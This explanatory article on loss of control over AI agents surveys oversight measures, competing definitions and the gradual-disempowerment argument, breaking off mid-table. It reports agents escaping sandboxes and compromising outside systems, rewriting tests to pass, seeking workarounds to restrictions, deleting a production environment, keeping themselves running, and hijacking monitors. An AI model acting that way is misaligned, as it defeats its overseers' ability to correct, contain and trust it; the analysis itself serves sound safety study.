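# Loss of control over agentic AI systems: what it would mean and how its probability might be quantified

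## AI agents and the means of overseeing them

Loss of control over AI agents means that people can no longer direct, constrain or stop AI systems that act in the world with little supervision. Writers disagree about how severe and lasting the loss must be to count. They disagree far more about how likely it is, with experts' estimates differing by factors of a hundred or more. The question became practical in the 2020s, when developers turned language models, which had mostly answered questions, into systems that run code, operate other software and send messages on a person's behalf.

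### What makes a system an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions with little supervision. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al., 2023), a white paper published by OpenAI, treats being agentic as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if it has harder goals, can reach them in more complex environments, copes better with the unexpected, and needs less human help. An agent need not be conscious, and a person usually supplies its goal.

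Coding agents are the most familiar kind. Suppose a programmer asks one to fix an invoice page that crashes whenever a customer has no postal address. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, a program that connects the model to tools. The model receives the request and produces text. When the text contains a command, such as opening a file or running tests, the scaffold executes it and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next command. This loop runs for minutes or hours, until the model produces a final message stating that the page now works. The programmer also sets the agent's permissions, which might let it edit a copy of the code but not change the live website or open customer records. Some agents can start other agents, called subagents, and give them parts of the task.

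The developer trains the model, the deployer builds the scaffold and the service around it, and the user sets the task. The developer and deployer are often the same company.

### What agents could do by late 2026

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation nonprofit METR introduced in 2025. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve puts that chance at 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as how long an agent works unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's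 chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it is not 50% on each one. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length and failed every time on another third.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) put the horizon of the best models at around 110 minutes and reported that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), introduced a new set of tasks, some far longer, because the old set could not give reliable readings above 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying figures from The Information, reports that the best models now manage tasks that take a person about a working week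 and that the doubling time has fallen to roughly 3.6 months.

AI agents do less well at work that calls for judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Records from inside the companies also show weaker performance than the benchmark does. Working without help, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff delegate to them (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). They do well at checking on training runs but fail on three quarters of the complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares the time horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks with those that companies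 observe in their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

Part of the gap comes from compounding errors. An agent that goes wrong on 1% of its steps, and cannot recover, completes 100 steps without error only about 37% of the time (0.99^100), so demanding higher reliability shortens the horizon a great deal. Another part comes from METR's choice of tasks, which are self-contained and mostly have results that a computer can check, while office work depends on context that nobody wrote down. Naam is right that the benchmark is a poor guide to how much of a researcher's job an agent can do. It may be a better guide to whether an agent could get past a technical safeguard, because that task has a checkable result and METR's tests include cybersecurity.

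The number of agents matters for oversight, as well as their skill. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of work inside the company, reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and that a growing number of researchers were running four or more agents at once, including subagents. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention. Outside the company, the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent product, grew fivefold in the first half of 2026, and requests for tasks of eight hours or more grew nearly tenfold. The Next Web reported these Codex figures in July and pointed out that they all came from OpenAI, which sells the product.

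### How people keep agents in check

Oversight begins with training and instructions, before an agent acts. Developers train a model to do what users mean, to ask when a request is unclear, and to fall back on sensible defaults when the user leaves something out. Shavit and colleagues suggest, as one such default, assuming that users would rather not have their money spent. The deployer and the user then add written instructions, for example to leave the billing code alone. These measures rely on the model having learned the behaviour the developer meant to teach and keeping to it in situations that training never covered, and no developer can guarantee either. After the events of summer 2026, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

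Limits on permissions do not depend on the model behaving well. If the agent fixing the invoice page has no password for the live website, a bad decision about that website does no damage. Deployers can also withhold whole classes of action, such as payments, or make an agent stop at intervals until a person renews its authorisation. But whoever sets the permissions has to foresee how harm could come about, and an agent may reach a forbidden result through an allowed action, for instance by sending a message that persuades a person to take the forbidden action. Restricting permissions also makes an agent less useful, which gives users a standing reason to grant more.

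For training and testing, developers use sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where a model can run code without reaching anything outside. OpenAI currently contains models this way during research, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Training takes place without an internet connection, and work halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The more skilled a model is at computer security, the harder it is to contain. In 2023 Shavit and colleagues already doubted that existing sandboxes would hold highly capable agents, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models got past isolation controls during an internal test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is also difficult to check in advance whether a sandbox will hold,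 since the obvious test is to let a capable agent try to escape.

Monitoring means watching what an agent does and, where possible, how it reasons. Most current agents write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can read this along with the log of actions. No human could keep up with the volume, so the monitor is usually another AI system. In the arrangement OpenAI described in August 2026, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the whole course of events. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses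 about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. Before the July incident, OpenAI had not applied such monitoring to all training and other runs that used tools.

The method assumes that the agent's written reasoning reflects what produces its actions, but early research found that sometimes it does not. The method also assumes that the monitor won't fail when the agent does, which is far from certain if the two are similar models. Shavit and colleagues describe a malicious text that hijacks the agent and then hijacks the monitor when the monitor reads it. A smaller, cheaper monitor may miss what a more capable agent is doing.

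Human approval requires a person to agree before an agent takes a consequential step, such as making a payment or changing a live website. This works if the person understands what the step will do and has the time and inclination to refuse. These conditions become harder to meet as the number of requests grows. Someone who must approve two hundred actions in an afternoon will start to approve them without checking, and Shavit and colleagues worry about approval becoming a "rubber stamp". At three agent-workdays to one human workday, people can approve only a small share of what agents do, and something other than the person, such as a rule or another AI system, has to choose which actions they review.

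The last resort is to switch the agent off. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can stop the output of models in its research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. Stopping quickly is easier than meeting the other requirements for a shutdown. Somebody must first notice a reason to stop, which depends on monitoring, and must know which agents and subagents are running and on whose machines. The agent must not be able to interfere with the order or have copies elsewhere. Stopping it must also not do too much harm. Halting an agent midway through scheduling a meeting might leave only two of five people invited, which is a nuisance. But switching off the banking system or the electricity grid would do great harm, and Shavit and colleagues foresaw that switching off agents might come to do similar harm.

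Developers use these measures together, expecting one to catch what another misses. This is less reliable if the measures fail for the same reasons, and a model that is very good at computer security could weaken several of them at once.

### Misalignment, reward hacking, capability and propensity

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues objectives other than those its developers or users intend. In a hypothetical example from Shavit and colleagues, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The term covers trivial cases like this one as well as alarming ones, and it does not imply malice.

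Reward hacking is getting a high score on a task in a way the task's designers did not intend. It arises from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, a coding agent scored on how many tests its code passes may rewrite the tests so that any code passes. If the grader does not detect the change, training makes the agent more likely to do it again.

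Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the chance. A coding agent with the right password may be able to delete a firm's customer database yet never do so in a hundred thousand sessions. Training works mainly on propensity, while permissions and sandboxes limit what an agent can do with the capabilities it has. Propensity is harder to measure, because a test shows only how a system behaves in tests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use than it once was.

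### Why anyone wants a probability

Laws and company policies now call for an assessment of this risk. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into legal duties. The European Union's AI Act imposes some of these duties, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers the models that fall under the Act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars even the further development of a model that reaches the highest capability threshold, unless safeguards leave the associated risks "sufficiently minimized". Applying that standard requires some idea of how much risk remains. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The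 proposal is distantly modeled on the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power.

Decisions about how fast to proceed depend on the same judgment, and slowing down can delay major training runs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in August. When it put extra restrictions on its Astra models that month, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on them fell by a further 59% within a week. OpenAI found that work on other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed.

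Suppose a pause costs *C* and lowers the probability of a disaster with damage *D* from *p* to *q*. On expected cost alone, the pause is worthwhile if (*p* − *q*) × *D* is greater than *C*. If one adviser's figures for *p* and *q* are a hundred times another's, the first may consider a two-week pause worthwhile when the second does not. Even a good estimate of *p* would not be enough to settle what a company or a government ought to do, because the comparison also depends on *q*, the risk that remains after the pause.

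## What it takes to be in control

A probability of losing control means little unless control is defined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes much of the writing on the subject for skipping this step, and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, such as an invoice page that no longer crashes. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, or winning the lottery, because no honest way of playing reliably brings a win. The reliability required depends on the goal. An engineer may want a machine to run 95% of the time, while a painter who wants to make good pictures can't state the required reliability as a number.

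Other writers define control more narrowly. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) treats it as a relation between two systems, in which A controls B if A can influence B to bring about the states A wants. Most official definitions of loss of control likewise concern control over the AI system itself. Chin and colleagues instead ask whether people get what they want, regardless of whether they control any particular machine. They point out that a farmer who cannot cook stays hungry after a good harvest. On their account, AI can make people lose control by causing enough disruption, even if it gains no control itself.

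The definition is so broad that missing a train counts as a loss of control, as Chin and colleagues accept. The probability that somebody somewhere will lose control in that sense is 1, so the definition helps with estimating risk only once someone has specified who might lose control, and over which goal.

### Four conditions, and how an AI agent can break them

Chin and colleagues derive four conditions for control, drawing largely on cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. The conditions apply to a person or organisation together with whatever they use to reach their goals, including any AI agents.

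Someone in control must be able to set goals and to change them when circumstances change. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport, for example, may lose the holiday if they cannot give up the original flight and book a later one. An agent can make it harder to set good goals by leading a user to overestimate what is attainable. A manager might promise a product within a week because the agent's first day of work went well. Later, a firm that has built its billing around an agent may find it too expensive to change the agent's goals.

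An agent can also replace its owner's goal. In December 2025 Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted and rewrote the environment of a cloud service called AWS Cost Explorer, and an outage of more than 13 hours followed. Chin and colleagues interpret this as an agent resetting goals that Amazon had inadvertently authorized it to reset. One could equally call it a failure of permissions. They acknowledge that the same accident often fits more than one of their conditions.

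Control also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. A programmer overseeing the agent that repairs the invoice page reads its log, judges whether the work is going well, and corrects or stops it if not. Sensing fails if the agent reports that the page works when it doesn't, or if the log runs to ten thousand lines and the programmer reads only the last fifty.

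People are not really deciding when they approve something they have not examined. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. According to the company's investigation, the promotion's slogan came from an AI tool. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed off without opening the attachments, and staff reportedly added the slogan afterwards without submitting it for approval. The tool wasn't an agent, but deployers rely on the same kind of approval to control agents.

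Intervention fails if an order comes too late or the agent does not treat it as binding. In *Position*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) tested agents under explicit restrictions. The agents often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another way to get the same result.

A control loop can work as designed and still be too weak. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a system needs a range of responses that matches the range of disturbances it meets. A heater that is strong enough for a mild winter may be too weak for a blizzard, and a thermostat that takes one reading a year is too slow to control the temperature. Unused capacity doesn't help, for example when the owner has capped the heater's output to save fuel.

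AI can upset this balance by multiplying the disturbances, for example when agents produce more work than people can review. Courts and scientific journals already struggle with the volume of AI-generated evidence and papers. AI can also reduce what people can do themselves. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and resolving routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven when people handled them. The company shrank its workforce. Service on unusual cases then got much worse, and Klarna went back to hiring people.

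Individuals can lose skills too. In an experiment that Chin and colleagues cite, people who had worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant solved 57% of the test problems after it was removed without warning, compared with 73% for people who had never had it. Such losses could make an off switch less useful, because halting an agent restores control only if someone can still do its work.

The last condition is that the parts of a system pursue goals sufficiently aligned with those of the whole. Chin and colleagues apply this to people as well as machines. A delivery driver may dislike the company and care mainly about playing the guitar, but still meets the condition if the parcels arrive. If the company pays a bonus for every barcode scanned at the right address, however, the driver can scan the parcels and keep them, which has the same structure as reward hacking. Software can also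 act against a company's goals, as in 2022, when Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that company policy did not allow. Parts can also clash with each other even when each does roughly what its owner wanted. Two booksellers on Amazon used automatic pricing programs that reacted to each other until the price of one book passed $23 million. Subagents sharing a task could fall into similar loops.

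Enforcing alignment usually reduces variety. A rule that keeps a driver or an agent aligned also removes responses that might be useful in an unforeseen situation.

### How freely a system interprets its orders

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) illustrates a similar tension with four kinds of control over a self-driving car whose passenger says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder. Under intention-based control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop. Yampolskiy called this third kind "aligned control", but *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) renamed it to avoid confusion with alignment in general.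 Under delegated control, the car drives to the gym without waiting for an order, because it judges that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Explicit control, in which a system follows orders literally, is dangerous because people give vague, mistaken and contradictory orders. It also can't be complete, since no system can obey the order "Disobey me". Giving the system more freedom to interpret orders makes accidents from literal obedience less likely, but it also makes the system's behaviour harder to predict. For example, an agent told to clean up a customer database might empty it if it takes the order literally, while an agent free to interpret "clean" might merge the records of two customers who share a name.

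Uuk and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully control a system with some autonomy, because they cannot reliably control actions they cannot predict. Yampolskiy is more pessimistic and concludes that people cannot have both control and safety, because they must either keep control and risk harm from their own bad orders or hand control to the machine.

These are good arguments that complete control is impossible, but people rarely need it. A passenger who doesn't know which rest stop the car will choose may still be confident that it will stop, and that it will drive on if told to. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about a shepherd, who can move a flock with a dog's help without directing each sheep. The passenger needs a few orders that the car always obeys, however freely it interprets the rest. Li and colleagues similarly define a system as controllable if people can stop,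 override, redirect or constrain it with explicit signals while it runs, and if it remains useful when they send none.

Yampolskiy's pessimism is mainly about a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He chose this as the worst case, and he considers partial safety worthless for it. Sorting control into four kinds does not show whether such a system would keep obeying a stop order, because that depends on its capabilities and propensities.

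### Control and alignment

Alignment concerns what a system aims at, while control concerns what people can make it do, so a system can be aligned without being under human control, and vice versa.

| | Controlled | Uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | A coding agent repairs the invoice page as the programmer meant, and stops when told to. | A car takes its passenger to the gym, which does the passenger good, but accepts no order to go elsewhere. |
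| **Misaligned** | A coding agent rewrites the tests so that any code passes. It cannot touch the live website, and the programmer notices and discards its work. | An agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it, on machines that its developer cannot reach. |

Sandboxes, restricted permissions and monitoring are meant to keep a system under control even if it is misaligned. Uuk and colleagues accept that this may work, since they write that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary.

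The claim that alignment is "sufficient" for control is open to dispute, because it implies that no system could be both aligned and uncontrolled. Li and colleagues disagree, arguing that a system may be safe in expectation and still fail to yield when someone tries to stop it. The disagreement depends on what alignment includes. If a car's developer wants to be able to stop it at any time, a car that won't stop is not perfectly aligned with the developer. But if alignment means serving the passenger's interests, or behaving well on average, an aligned car can easily be out of control. These weaker senses are the relevant ones for existing agents, since no developer can guarantee perfect alignment.

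An aligned but uncontrolled system might do no harm for years. But if such a system is driving a passenger to the gym, and the passenger injures a knee and no longer wants to go, they can't change the destination. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the passenger lost control before the injury, because they had already lost the ability to reset the goal.

### Whose control, and over what

Any statement about control of an AI agent has to specify who holds it, such as the user, the developer, a state or humanity as a whole. If an outsider hijacks an agent, the outsider controls it and the owner does not. Yampolskiy writes, "If a random user is allowed to control AI you are not controlling it." Uuk and colleagues take the developer's perspective. Chin and colleagues add that an agent's goals range from day-to-day operations to long-term strategy, and that control can fail at one level and remain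 at another.

In one of their cases, a user loses control while the developer keeps it. In early 2026, a team at the chipmaker AMD was using Anthropic's model Claude for coding. After a February update, AMD's AI director, Stella Laurenzo, posted publicly that her team was putting in the same effort, but that the model was using 80 times as many requests and 64 times as much output to produce "demonstrably worse results".

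The AMD team had lost control over a particular goal, getting work of a certain quality for a predictable amount of effort and computing. It could measure the decline but did not decide how the model changed. Anthropic could still alter, restrict or withdraw Claude, so by the developer's standard no loss of control had occurred. AMD also kept control at other levels, since its engineers could write the code themselves or switch to another company's model, and the firm's larger goals remained within reach.

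Low-level losses of control sometimes spread to higher levels. A delivery company can replace one truck that skids off the road, but it can no longer deliver on time after an earthquake stops most of its drivers. Businesses that use AI may be exposed to such shared failures because so many rely on the same suppliers. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025. A fault in one widely used model could put thousands of firms in the AMD team's position at once, and a system that only a foreign company could correct might disrupt a state's public services.

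Increasing one party's control can also reduce another's, as when a government uses AI to restrict what its citizens may say. Humanity is the hardest holder of control to define, since it has no central authority and no agreed list of goals. Even so, it has occasionally completed something like a control loop. For example, scientists detected that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer gradually began to recover.

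### Was there control to lose, and is it always good?

In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Edward A. Lee (2021) writes of technology, "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He argues that technology develops by something like Darwinian evolution. Engineers supply the mutations, but the tools they inherit and the culture that takes up their products shape the result more than their deliberate decisions do. Lee borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who observed that Breton boatbuilders copied the boats that came back. The bad ones sank and nobody copied them, so in a sense the sea designed the boats. Lee also finds the idea that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything absurd. *Are We In Control?* (Lee, 2024) adds that even if every deliberate design decision were ethical, this would give little assurance about the outcome.

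A programmer could accept all of this about the course of technology and still be able to switch off a coding agent. If the programmer later became unable to stop it, they would have lost some control. Even for technology as a whole, Lee concedes that people can nudge the process, as gentle pushes can redirect a supertanker. Chin and colleagues would call that control if it reliably leads where people want to go, which is their answer to two social theorists, Watson and Brezovec, who argue that outsiders can perturb a social system but never command it. The ozone agreement is also hard to reconcile with Lee's claim about collective control.

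Lee's argument does show that a baseline is missing. Nobody has measured how much control humanity had over technology before AI agents arrived, so it is hard to say how much they have reduced it. This is much less of a problem for a particular developer and agent, because the developer can check whether the agent stops when told to.

Another objection is that control is not always good. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose argument Chin and colleagues discuss, points out that people admire self-control but regard complete control over another person, as in slavery, as wrong in itself. If an AI system were a person, or resembled one closely enough to symbolise one, complete control over it might also be objectionable, but giving up control might be unsafe. Vacek replies that people neither need nor should want complete control, and that limited but considerable control is enough. People often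 exercise that kind of control over one another without doing wrong. For example, an employer may tell an employee to stop a piece of work but may not dictate the employee's religion.

Nyholm's objection is more about what people should build than about whether they have lost control of what they have built. It applies most strongly to humanlike robots and only weakly to a coding agent with no human form, unless such agents turn out to have moral standing of their own. Even then, the limited control that Vacek defends would include ordering an agent to stop work.

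## When control counts as lost

Legislation and official reports differ widely on how badly things must go wrong before control counts as lost. Under one American bill, an agent disobeying a single instruction would count as a loss of control. On the strictest reading of some other definitions, almost nothing would count except a disaster from which humanity never recovers.

### Official and legal definitions

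Some definitions depend on whether people could regain control. Bengio and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition of their report had said "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that this left it unclear whether a case would count as loss of control if recovery were possible but slow and expensive. The 2026 wording includes such cases. Bengio and colleagues exclude the unwanted behaviour of present-day systems, which they discuss under reliability.

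The Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities that scientists from companies, universities and government institutes draw up at meetings in Singapore, keeps the older phrase. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) applied it to advanced AI systems "such as AGI" (artificial general intelligence), by which it means AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) dropped the mention of AGI. An agent can be hard to get rid of even if it can't do most human work. Casper and Mindermann report credible fears that some systems will soon resemble an "invasive species in cyberspace", and they mention existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running.

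The European Union's definition concerns "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not mention recovery. It appears in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Georgetown University's CSET describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, and is quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). The word "or" leaves it unclear whether people must lose all three abilities or just one. If one is enough, an agent that ignores an instruction but stops on command counts. However, the Code also treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and Stix and colleagues note that such a risk must have a "significant impact on the Union market", which one disobedient agent would not have.

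The broadest definition is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is. In the text that Stix and colleagues quote, the term covers a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, deviates from rules, alters safety constraints without authorization, operates beyond its intended scope, pursues unintended goals, or subverts oversight or shutdown. A final clause adds systems that "otherwise" behave unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity". The harm condition seems to apply only to that clause. If so, the definition would include an agent that sorts a spreadsheet alphabetically after being told to sort it by date.

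California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, defines loss-of-control incidents partly by the harm they cause. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the state's Office of Emergency Services must set up a way to report "critical safety incidents". An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly lists among these incidents "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The entry does not define loss of control itself. A small lapse might qualify if it broke someone's arm, but a model that spread around the world without hurting anyone would not.

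The American research organisation RAND also ties loss of control to consequences. Its report on emergency preparedness, quoted by Stix and colleagues, describes human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, control is lost only when a system diverges so far from its authorized constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert outcomes that nobody wanted.

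| Definition | What must fail | How capable the AI must be | Is harm required? | Must recovery be impossible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues: *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Everyone's control of the system | General-purpose, and far more capable than the systems of early 2026 | No | Impossible or extremely costly |
| Tegmark and colleagues: Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Human control of the system | "Advanced", with AGI as the example | No | There must be no clear path to it |
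| Casper and Mindermann: Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Human control of the system | "Advanced" | No | There must be no clear path to it |
| European Commission: Code of Practice, 2025 | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | General-purpose, no level given | Not in the definition, but a systemic risk must affect the EU market significantly | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Obedience to instructions, rules, intended scope or oversight | Any AI system | Only under the final clause | No |
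| California's SB 53, 2025 | Not specified | A frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury | No |
| RAND, 2025 | Adequate human oversight | Autonomous and general-purpose | Yes, with potential for catastrophe | No |
| Institute for Security and Technology | The operator's ability to prevent, constrain or revert outcomes | No level given | Any undesired outcome is enough | Arguably, since the operator cannot revert the outcome |

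The disagreement about harm reflects a distinction safety engineers make between a hazard, which is a state that will cause damage if conditions are bad enough, and the damage itself. A driver whose brakes fail on an empty road is in a hazardous state even if the car rolls gently to a halt. A definition of loss of control that requires harm leaves out similar cases, where people avoided harm only by luck. Barrett and colleagues report that most writers treat loss of control as a hazard in this sense, though one, Francesca Gomez, considers it a psychological harm in its own right.

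Older industries offer little guidance on how to define loss of control. Stix and colleagues found that aviation agencies use the term for an aircraft that leaves its intended flight path, while nuclear regulators use it both for runaway chain reactions and for radioactive material that a company has misplaced.

### Active and passive loss

Loss of control is active when an AI system works against oversight, for example by disabling a monitor or resisting a shutdown. It is passive when people hand over decisions until their oversight no longer has any effect. For example, a bank's loan officers might check all of an agent's recommendations at first, later check only a sample, and eventually lack the staff and knowledge to overrule the agent, even though it has done nothing except recommend loans.

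Bengio and colleagues report some evidence of habits that could lead to a loss of control. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra effort. In a clinical study, doctors who had used AI-assisted diagnosis for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. These findings concern individuals, who may be able to relearn a skill. They are far from showing that a bank or a ministry could become unable to take back control of its decisions.

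A person could also deliberately release an agent from human control. This fits neither description, because the agent is following its instructions and nobody has drifted into losing control. Casper and Mindermann count such releases as a possible route to loss of control. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the motive might be malice or an ethical objection to restricting AI systems, and that such objections could become more common as people grow attached to these systems.

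Loss of control can also be sudden or gradual. Barrett and colleagues, summarizing other researchers, contrast a "decisive" loss, an open and quick takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which weaknesses build up until an event triggers a collapse. Active and passive losses can each happen at either speed. For example, an agent working against oversight could gather access over several years, and a government could hand its power grid to an automated system in an afternoon.

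Industrial accidents can follow a gradual accumulation of weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues draw on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who observed that control systems often degrade while nothing is going wrong. Staff grow complacent, and their understanding of the process they supervise becomes outdated. Then some event exposes several weaknesses at once. Leveson warns investigators against addressing only the event that triggered the accident, because an organisation that let its controls decay will have another accident.

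When control decays this way, it is hard to say when people lost it. Stix and colleagues call a situation a "state of vulnerability" if AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability for one malfunction to cause a disaster. They count control as lost only once the malfunction occurs. Chin and colleagues focus on what people are able to do, and on their account control may have been lost long before then.

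### Disempowerment without a rebellion

The best-known argument about gradual loss of control does not involve a disobedient agent. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Another is that these institutions need people to function. A firm has to offer wages that workers will accept, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all withhold their cooperation.

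If AI systems can do this work more cheaply, institutions need people less, and the pressure to serve them weakens even though nobody has decided that it should. Similarly, a government that gets its money from oil can be less responsive to its taxpayers.

Competition makes the process hard to stop, since a firm that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't. Changes in one area also drive changes in others. Companies run largely by AI could use their wealth to push for laws that make it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence over its own institutions even if each AI system did roughly what its owner wanted.

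The argument assumes that AI will replace most human work, which economists dispute. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI use and overall employment, and others that found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The argument also assumes that votes and property rights will not protect people who have lost their economic usefulness. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, because they do little paid work and many governments treat them well. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, a safeguard that would be missing if hardly anyone worked. The conclusion that the loss would be permanent is the least secure part, since obedient AI systems could also help people notice the trend and reverse it. Still, better alignment with users would not solve the problem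 the argument describes, because the AI systems in it are already obedient.

The Singapore Consensus clearly covers this case. Both versions include "passively ceding control", and Casper and Mindermann cite Kulveit and colleagues. The wording in Bengio and colleagues' report would fit too, but they limit their discussion to active loss and treat some passive loss as a threat to human autonomy. RAND's definition could apply, since it depends on oversight failing. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill mostly leaves the case out because the agents follow their instructions. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition also mostly leaves it out, because the agents stay within their authorized constraints. The EU Code is hard to apply because it concerns people's ability to direct a model, and in this story they can still direct each one. SB 53 would apply only if someone died or was injured.

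### Apollo Research's scale

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, replaced the yes-or-no question of whether control has been lost with a scale. They derived the scale from disasters that other writers had described.

A review of 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies collected passages that explained in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. It kept those that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control: those in the EU Code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus. That left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Of those 12, four end in human extinction, two involve engineered pandemics, two involve the breakdown of critical infrastructure, and the other four are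 a war, a cyberattack, an economic collapse and a case of mass manipulation.

The scale has two dimensions, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the event, which requires both keeping the AI from doing further damage and halting the damage already under way. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting an event to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway, without having to stand the fallen ones back up.

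They measure both dimensions in money, on the reasoning that worse and longer disasters cost more. For damage of *D* dollars, the score is

100 × log₁₀(*D*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

so that $1 of damage scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold increase in damage adds about 6.8 points. The table applies the formula to some of their estimates.

| Scenario | Estimated damage | Score |
|---|---|---|
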